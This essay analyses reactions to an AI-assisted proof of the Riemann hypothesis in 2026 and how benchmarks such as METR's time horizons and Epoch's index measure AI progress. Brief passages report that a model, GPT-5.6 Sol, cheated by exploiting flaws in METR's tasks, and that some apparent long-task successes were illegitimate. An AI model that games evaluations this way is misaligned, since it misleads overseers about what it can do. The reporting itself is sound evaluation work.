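Few people expected a proof in 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The table shows forecasts reported by Mowshowitz, by Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and by Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

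| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | Someone resolves the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
| 2026, before the proof | Superforecasters | 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem falls by the end of the year |
| Days before the proof | Metaculus users | Someone resolves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 |
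| About a week before the market's new price | Traders in a prediction market | About 5% chance that someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 |
| Within a week of the proof | Traders in the same market | Above 50% |

Between July and November, the Metaculus date had already moved up by at least five years, so forecasters had noticed AI's progress in mathematics and still underestimated it. They probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, because, as Mowshowitz points out, many users do not keep updating their forecasts, so the published date partly reflects what they thought months before.

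A central estimate of 2035 is also compatible with an early proof. If a forecaster thinks a proof is equally likely every year and has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, the chance in the first year is about 7%. The proof was a large surprise to such a forecaster, but it did not contradict the forecast. Claude did worse, because when asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

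The market on P versus NP, another famous open problem, moved much more sharply. The question is whether a computer can always quickly find answers that it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the earlier price of 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction. The prices for different dates also made little sense together. Traders put the chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, only 37 days away, at 16%, which he thought was too high, while he thought the odds for 2029 and later were too low.

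In a market with few traders, one or two enthusiastic buyers can move the price a long way, and nobody may bother to correct it. Mowshowitz had not known that this market existed. The Riemann proof may not have caused the whole rise, because traders also had good reason to react to another result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released machine-checked proofs of a conjecture closely related to P versus NP.

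These numbers are good evidence that people perceive a shift in AI and mathematics, but they measure beliefs about AGI only indirectly. More directly, VentureBeat reported that on 25 November Shane Legg of Google DeepMind moved his long-standing forecast for AGI to an earlier date. The timing suggests a connection to the proof, but many other results came out that month.

Some people were hardly surprised. In October, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that had most of the same consequences for number theory. The night before the full proof was announced, a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. When Aaronson's nine-year-old son was told about the proof, he said he wasn't surprised at this point.

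### A warning named in advance

Häggström recounts that in 2024 Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked the proof, warned that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, goes further in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The record is less clear than he suggests. Williams traces some of the problem's symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom's example is about an AI pursuing a harmless-sounding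 goal by disastrous means, and he does not claim in it that an AI able to prove the hypothesis must be close to superintelligence.

Häggström found a similar problem in his own memory. He had meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early mention of the Riemann hypothesis, but when he checked, he found that it was about P versus NP. People can forget a warning that has become inconvenient, and they can also remember one as more specific than it was.

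Even a precise sign can lose force before it appears. How much a proof should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if dangerously advanced AI was near than if it was not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a proof if such AI is near ÷ chance of a proof if it is not)

To use invented figures, suppose that in 2024 someone put the first chance at 50% and the second at 1%, so that a proof would multiply their odds by 50. After OpenAI released around 700 AI solutions to open problems at once in October 2026, the same person might reasonably have concluded that AI could become superb at mathematics without becoming dangerous in general, and raised the second chance to 10%. The proof in November would then multiply their odds by only five. The order of events matters because lowering the value of the sign in October was a response to evidence, whereas lowering it on 21 November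 needs more explanation.

### What the proof means

Yudkowsky's best argument is that no AI company picked the Riemann hypothesis for being easy for AI, since it had been the most famous problem in mathematics for generations. Companies can try many famous problems and announce whichever ones turn out to be easy for AI, so a list of successes can make their systems look more capable than they are. One critic suggested that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, agreed that this was possible but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

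Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company producing a huge quantity of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade but shows that the process works. He does not say that AGI has arrived, but he thinks the same methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI.

That last step is less certain. One of Sutherland's checkers accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, which left little doubt that it was correct. A laboratory may need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea improves AI models, and the result may still be ambiguous. Williams suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This would count against AGI, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky. AI research has more in common with mathematics and coding than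 with planning weddings, so a system with this weakness could still speed up AI research.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had asked for evidence when Jensen Huang declared AGI in September, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that AGI has not arrived, because AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. He also stresses how much the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more built over several years, and that biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else.

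The point about tools is stronger than the point about guidance. Human mathematicians often depend on collaborators for the idea that starts a proof, and nobody concludes they lack general intelligence. If AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, a system could need Alpöge's help here and still qualify. The Deep Blue comparison is also imperfect, because Claude can also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. But Marcus is right that a system's success on problems where a computer can check every step doesn't show how well it will do on other problems. He says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

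Kit Yates, a mathematician, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment "we realised that AI had overtaken humans" in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. He compares it to Move 37, an unexpected move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that became a symbol of machine creativity. Yates does not say when AI overtook humans, and the hundreds of results from October suggest that the shift was already well under way. His view became bolder as the evidence improved. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, had called it "Huge news, if true."

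A proof that an AI produced jointly with humans is weak evidence that AI has overtaken them. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, also had a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. He said it was far from ready and had a number of problems. If he or others can repair it, people were closer to a solution than the reactions to Claude's success implied. Yates could still be right about mathematics as a whole, since no human has produced hundreds of major results in a few months.

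In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof". They argue that mathematicians have valued proofs because one person can explain the ideas to another, who can then check the argument independently. Formal code can establish that a statement is true without giving anyone an understanding of the ideas. Aaronson similarly expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

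This objection is about what mathematics is for, and it gives almost no reason to doubt the AI's ability. If a student handed in a correct solution that no teacher could follow, the teachers might refuse to publish it, but they could hardly say the student couldn't solve the problem. The objection may also weaken over time, because the rewritten proof is more than 200 times shorter and readable explanations have begun to appear.

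Most of these people could still disagree even if they agreed on everything that has happened so far. Marcus and someone who thinks AGI has arrived may differ only on whether AGI must work without expert guidance, which is a matter of definition. De Toffoli and Duede disagree with those celebrating the result about what counts as a proof. But Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about facts. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work far beyond mathematics and Marcus doubts it, so AI's record in other fields over the next few years should show who was closer. How much Claude needed Alpöge is also a factual question, which Anthropic could investigate by giving the same model a comparable problem with and without a mathematician's help.

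### Investors, headlines and the public

Investors did not respond as though AGI had arrived. The proof came out on the second day of public trading in Anthropic's shares. The shares were already down that morning, before the New York market opened (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*), and at midday they were down about 12% (Lee, 2026, *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*). The following Tuesday they fell below their $83 IPO price (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*).

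Yates had published his first article by 10:05 a.m. New York time on Friday, so investors had most of the trading day to react, although Marcus wrote that the news broke just after the market closed.

The fall in Anthropic's shares does not mean that investors thought the proof was unimportant. Technology shares were dropping sharply for other reasons, and Nvidia lost 14% the same day (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares might have fallen further without the proof. Share prices also depend on expected profits, and the journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus quotes, pointed out that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract.

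The news reached a wide audience, unlike GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test the year before. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), doesn't mention the mathematician who guided the work, although the summary beneath it says that Claude "helped". Someone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that the chatbot had worked alone. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, wrote that the proof "changes everything". VentureBeat wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but said in the same sentence that the Singularity had not arrived and that humans still set the agenda. The article doesn't define the threshold, so nobody can test the claim.

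No pollster seems to have published a survey by early December that could show whether the proof changed public opinion. The best test would be to repeat a question asked before November, such as Morning Consult's September question about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even if more people now expected such a discovery, other AI news since September would make it hard to attribute the change to the proof alone.

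### AI effect or fair correction?

Some people who thought that proving the Riemann hypothesis was far beyond AI now say that the proof is little evidence of general intelligence. They may be discounting the achievement because AI has now done it (the AI effect), or they may have learned that proving the hypothesis was a poor sign of general intelligence, as playing chess was.

Their statements from before the proof are the best guide. Marcus's 2024 prediction about verifiable methods supports him, because it gave a reason to expect more success in mathematics than elsewhere. But Häggström recalls that in September of that year, Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus foresaw that mathematics would benefit most, but apparently not how far AI would get in it. His argument that AGI would not have needed Alpöge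 would be more convincing if he had set that condition before the proof.

Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, said his view of what AI could do had not changed when AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he said that finding one counterexample is different from proving a general statement. A proof has to cover every case. The Riemann result is a proof, so neither Blumberg nor anyone else who applies his standard can dismiss it for that reason. If he dismissed it for a new reason, he would need to explain why he had not thought of it before.

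People who welcome the sign should meet the same standard. Sutherland's warning included a date and an event that others could check, but Sutherland did not say what would follow, how soon, or whether a proof guided by a mathematician would count. Without those details, believers can treat almost any later event as confirmation, and sceptics can always find a reason to exclude the proof.

Aaronson now regards P versus NP as the last great problem of this kind. Anyone who thinks an AI solution to it would show that AGI had arrived can write that down now, along with how much human help would stop the solution from counting.

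## What benchmarks show about the pace of progress

The best-known measure does not clearly show that AI's abilities jumped in November 2025, when many programmers changed how they worked. If there had been a jump, models released that month should have done far better than slightly older ones on the same tasks. Their results fit a trend of very fast growth that had already sped up in 2024. Some evidence, mostly from one company's models, suggests that progress sped up again from about October 2025.

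### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced that measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Another task, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

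METR first gave most of the tasks to professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed each successful attempt. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of those times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each AI system then tried every task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. To each system's results METR fitted a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

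p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that best match the system's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve predicts success about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one hour and 40% of the time on tasks that take 24 hours.

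Finally, METR plotted each system's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

A curve with only two adjustable numbers can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on those short tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped below 50% at a longer task length.

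The human times are also rough. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The people it timed were new to each project, and people who know a project can be much faster. On real problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

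### Was late 2025 a break in the trend?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days (107 to 161). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, puts the latest estimate at 129 days (104 to 158).

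Progress sped up around 2024, before the coding agents of late 2025. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.5, which several programmers credited with changing their minds, looks like a leap on METR's original set of tasks but not on the enlarged set. On the original set, the horizon more than doubled in three and a half months, from 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, far faster than the trend. On the enlarged set, it rose by only half, from 214 to 320 minutes. Doubling every 131 days would have brought it to about 380 minutes.

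The enlarged set is the better one, so progress in late 2025 was probably on trend, and METR also described growth over that year as consistent with the past. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is so wide that a real jump of 50% could easily go undetected. The table gives METR's later, corrected figures for Opus 4.5 and the models that followed, as Metavert lists them.

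| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success (95% interval) | Horizon at 80% success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
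| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, almost two and a half times that of Opus 4.5 only two and a half months earlier. The trend predicts about 7.4 hours. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference between the two estimates came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that Opus 4.6 did unusually well. At 80% success, its horizon was hardly longer than that of GPT-5.2.

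Mythos Preview, in April 2026, is the better candidate for a jump. Its 80% horizon was nearly four times that of Opus 4.5, from about four and a half months earlier, whereas the trend would have predicted a doubling. Even for this model, the trend's prediction of about 1.7 hours is just inside the interval around its estimate.

METR's chart has changed how people see AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported on 25 February that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". METR had added Opus 4.6 five days earlier, with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, but in March it corrected a statistical mistake and lowered the figure to 12 hours.

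Progress surprised even people who follow the chart closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes an earlier forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had reached half of that by February. The choice of trend explains much of the surprise. Starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach about 20 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 42 hours if it doubled every 129 days.

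By spring the models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

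As of October, METR's file had no time horizon for any newer frontier model. A Chinese news site reported horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes for GPT-6, but these are exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.6, so the site probably attached them to the wrong model.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly improving at skills useful for AI research and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

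### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses item response theory to do this, because a simple average would not work when benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. The same method lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

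Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a mathematics index of the same kind. The model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer fits the values for all models and questions together to match the known results as closely as possible. Suppose models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another. B's results show how the two benchmarks compare in difficulty, so A and C can be placed on one scale even though they never answered the same question. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

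In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the performance of later models. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the others. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

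Measured ability jumped in 2024, about a year before the programmers' turning point. WeirdML showed no sign of a speed-up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. That test also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained for. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training works especially well.

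Evidence of a second speed-up appeared in November 2026, after a METR team had spent 11 weeks studying progress at Anthropic using the company's own version of the index. The team estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so METR was comparing the new pace with one that was already fast.

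The date fits the programmers' reports well, and many of them were using Anthropic's models. But the estimate describes faster progress over a whole year, not a leap in one month. It is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The industry as a whole may therefore have sped up much less than Anthropic did.

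METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, though it thought other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

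Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such estimates. No measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius are equal, so a rise from 130 to 135 on the index may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 150 to 155. Each point on the index does raise the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor, but that may not match what people mean by "much better". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that the same progress can look exponential or bounded depending on the scoring rule.

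### Scoring AGI itself

Neither time horizons nor the ECI specifies a level that counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* sets that level at 100%, using a well-educated adult as the standard. Hendrycks and his co-authors took ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. They left out physical skills.

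| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, or roughly one point a month, but two scores cannot show whether the rise was smooth or sudden. The breakdown of the scores is more useful because it shows the largest gap, which is that neither model could store what it learned from recent experience, as new employees do.

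*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a simple average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The usual alternative, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, gives GPT-5 a score of zero because of its missing memory. The equal weights are just as open to question, since GPT-5 would score 44 out of 70, or 63%, if vision, hearing and speed were left out.

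Aguilera Briones separates the theory from what Hendrycks and his co-authors added to it. The ten abilities came from research on people, so a developer cannot quietly drop one after its model does badly. But the team had to decide for itself how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark, because the human research does not settle those questions.

Nobody seems to have published widely used scores for the models of 2026. The framework is a list of things that somebody has to test by hand. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the scores in the original paper. The best-known attempt to measure the distance to AGI therefore does not show whether that distance shrank suddenly in the past year.

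### Saturated tests and leaked questions

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, is the standard example. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores cannot legitimately go much higher, as Understanding AI explains. Epoch AI's measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but anyone who followed only MMLU would have concluded that it stopped that year.

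Researchers write harder tests as models master the existing ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring above 90% on the popular tests. Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on the exam, but experts told Live Science in *Acing this new AI exam* that this did not mean AGI had arrived. Harder questions are also harder to mark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible, so correct answers to them would be marked wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more generally that AI is outpacing the tests built to measure it.

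Scores can also be too high. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This contamination can happen by accident, because people copy test questions across the web. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate. METR took the large effect of removing those tasks mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the result.

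Keeping the questions secret prevents direct copying, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that happened to train its models on those topics could have raised their time horizon without making them better at software in general.

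### Tidy tasks and messy work

Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while most jobs involve other people, missing information and changing goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Tidy tests may therefore overstate what AI can do without overstating how fast it is improving.

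That finding is from early 2025, and none of the tasks was as messy as ordinary office work. METR's newer tasks are messier. In one, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed such tests and said the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

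Models also fail at some much simpler tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested models on visual tasks such as counting faces or following tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its high scores in reasoning and coding.

Wiblin (2026) calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Recent gains in coding are a preview of what will happen in other jobs if the gap closes as models become generally better, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI if each messy task needs its own training.

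### Easy questions, many times over

People notice a model's uneven abilities most when it can prove theorems but gets something obvious wrong. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests how often this happens. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

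Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Under this rule, a single mistake can greatly lower a model's score. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is only one in three. The top five models still averaged more than the roughly 60% they would have scored if their mistakes had been spread evenly over all questions, because the mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions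 it sometimes got right.

Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models think longer helped a lot with text and symbols but very little with images. People, by contrast, were best at the visual questions and worse at logic and arithmetic.

These results do not show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried each original question once, and on those in the final test they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four solved. Nobody asked the participants to answer 16 questions in a row without a mistake. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday requests.

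Still, the results help explain why two people can try the same model and form opposite opinions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three, so someone who happened to ask the hard one would think the model was stupid.

### Benchmarks and anecdotes compared

Benchmarks and personal reports have nearly opposite weaknesses, as the table shows.

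| | Benchmarks | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Every system gets the same tasks, but a few of them can sway the result | Whoever decides to post, about whatever they were working on |
| Repeatability | Testers can repeat each task and calculate error bars | Projects, tools and users all change between one model and the next |
| Relevance to real work | Tasks are mostly tidy, short and automatically scored | The work is real, but it is one person's work |
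| Speed of reporting | Weeks, and some models never get a result | Hours |
| Ease of gaming | Companies can train for the test, and models can cheat | Enthusiasts and promoters can post only the successes |

By the time METR published its time horizon for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, more than three weeks after the model's release, some programmers had already changed how they worked. METR says a measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks. Observers who wait for the benchmark will notice a change late, but the earlier anecdotes include false alarms.

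Gaming is a problem for both benchmarks and enthusiastic posts about AI. According to Metavert, METR judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on its tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR could discover this because it had records of every attempt, but readers of a post cannot count the failures its author left out.

Surveying many users reduces the sampling problem but doesn't correct their errors of judgment. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

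Humanity's First Exam began with screenshots that users posted on X and Reddit after each major release, showing the new model failing at elementary tasks. Standard benchmarks largely missed these failures because they used increasingly hard questions and counted single successes. The screenshots alone could have been rare flukes that someone had hunted for. Kelly and colleagues used them to choose categories, wrote new questions, and found that some of the weaknesses were consistent and that many models shared them.

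GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, but METR's benchmark showed progress that they had missed. On the benchmark's original tasks, the model had a time horizon of 138 minutes, compared with 94 for o3 less than four months earlier. This 47% increase is almost exactly what would be expected from a seven-month doubling time.

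## Why steady progress can feel sudden

METR's time horizons grew quickly but fairly regularly through 2025, yet many programmers remember a sudden change near the end of that year. Both can be true, because a small gain in reliability can turn a long job from a near-certain failure into a likely success. Progress can also seem sudden when people rarely check on AI, misjudge fast growth, or all check in the same week. The evidence is strongest for the effects of reliability and unequal exposure to frontier models, and weakest for misjudged growth, because the experiments on it were about topics other than AI.

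### Small gains on long tasks

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The agent's chance of finishing is:

chance of success = p^n

On a 50-step task, an agent that gets 95% of steps right succeeds about 8% of the time, and one that gets 99% right succeeds about 61% of the time. A tester who checks single steps sees a four-point improvement, while a user who hands over the whole task sees an agent that used to fail nearly always and now usually succeeds.

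Turning the formula around gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate, s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 95% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 14 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that short tests can make progress look as if it is slowing. The increase from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it makes the longest task the agent can complete half the time ten times longer.

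The table shows what the formula gives when the error rate per step keeps halving.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 4% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% | 21% |
| 0.3125% | 97% | 86% | 46% |

Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so at METR's recent pace, moving from one row to the next would take a little over four months. Success on the 50-step task would rise from 8% to 53% in under nine months, which is fast but not sudden. The user's decision to adopt the agent is more abrupt. Handing over the job saves time only once the success rate is high enough that checking and repairing the agent's work takes less time than doing the job by hand. A programmer who needed a 50% success rate would not have used the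 agent at 28%, but would have started using it a little over four months later.

Other jobs need much higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculates that if time horizons double every seven months, agents that complete a task half the time will take about four more years to complete it 99% of the time. With a doubling time of 129 days, they would take a little over two. Programmers can start using agents early because they can run tests and discard the failures, but a payroll office needs nearly every payment to be correct. Even with steady progress, different occupations could therefore reach their turning points years apart.

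### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of failure and that the agent never repairs a mistake. But if an agent gets only 95% of steps right and then catches and fixes four in five of its mistakes, just 1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its success rate on 50 steps is again about 61%. A coding agent that learned to test and correct its own work could make this whole jump in success without becoming more accurate at any single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more detailed model and also finds that survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

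Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

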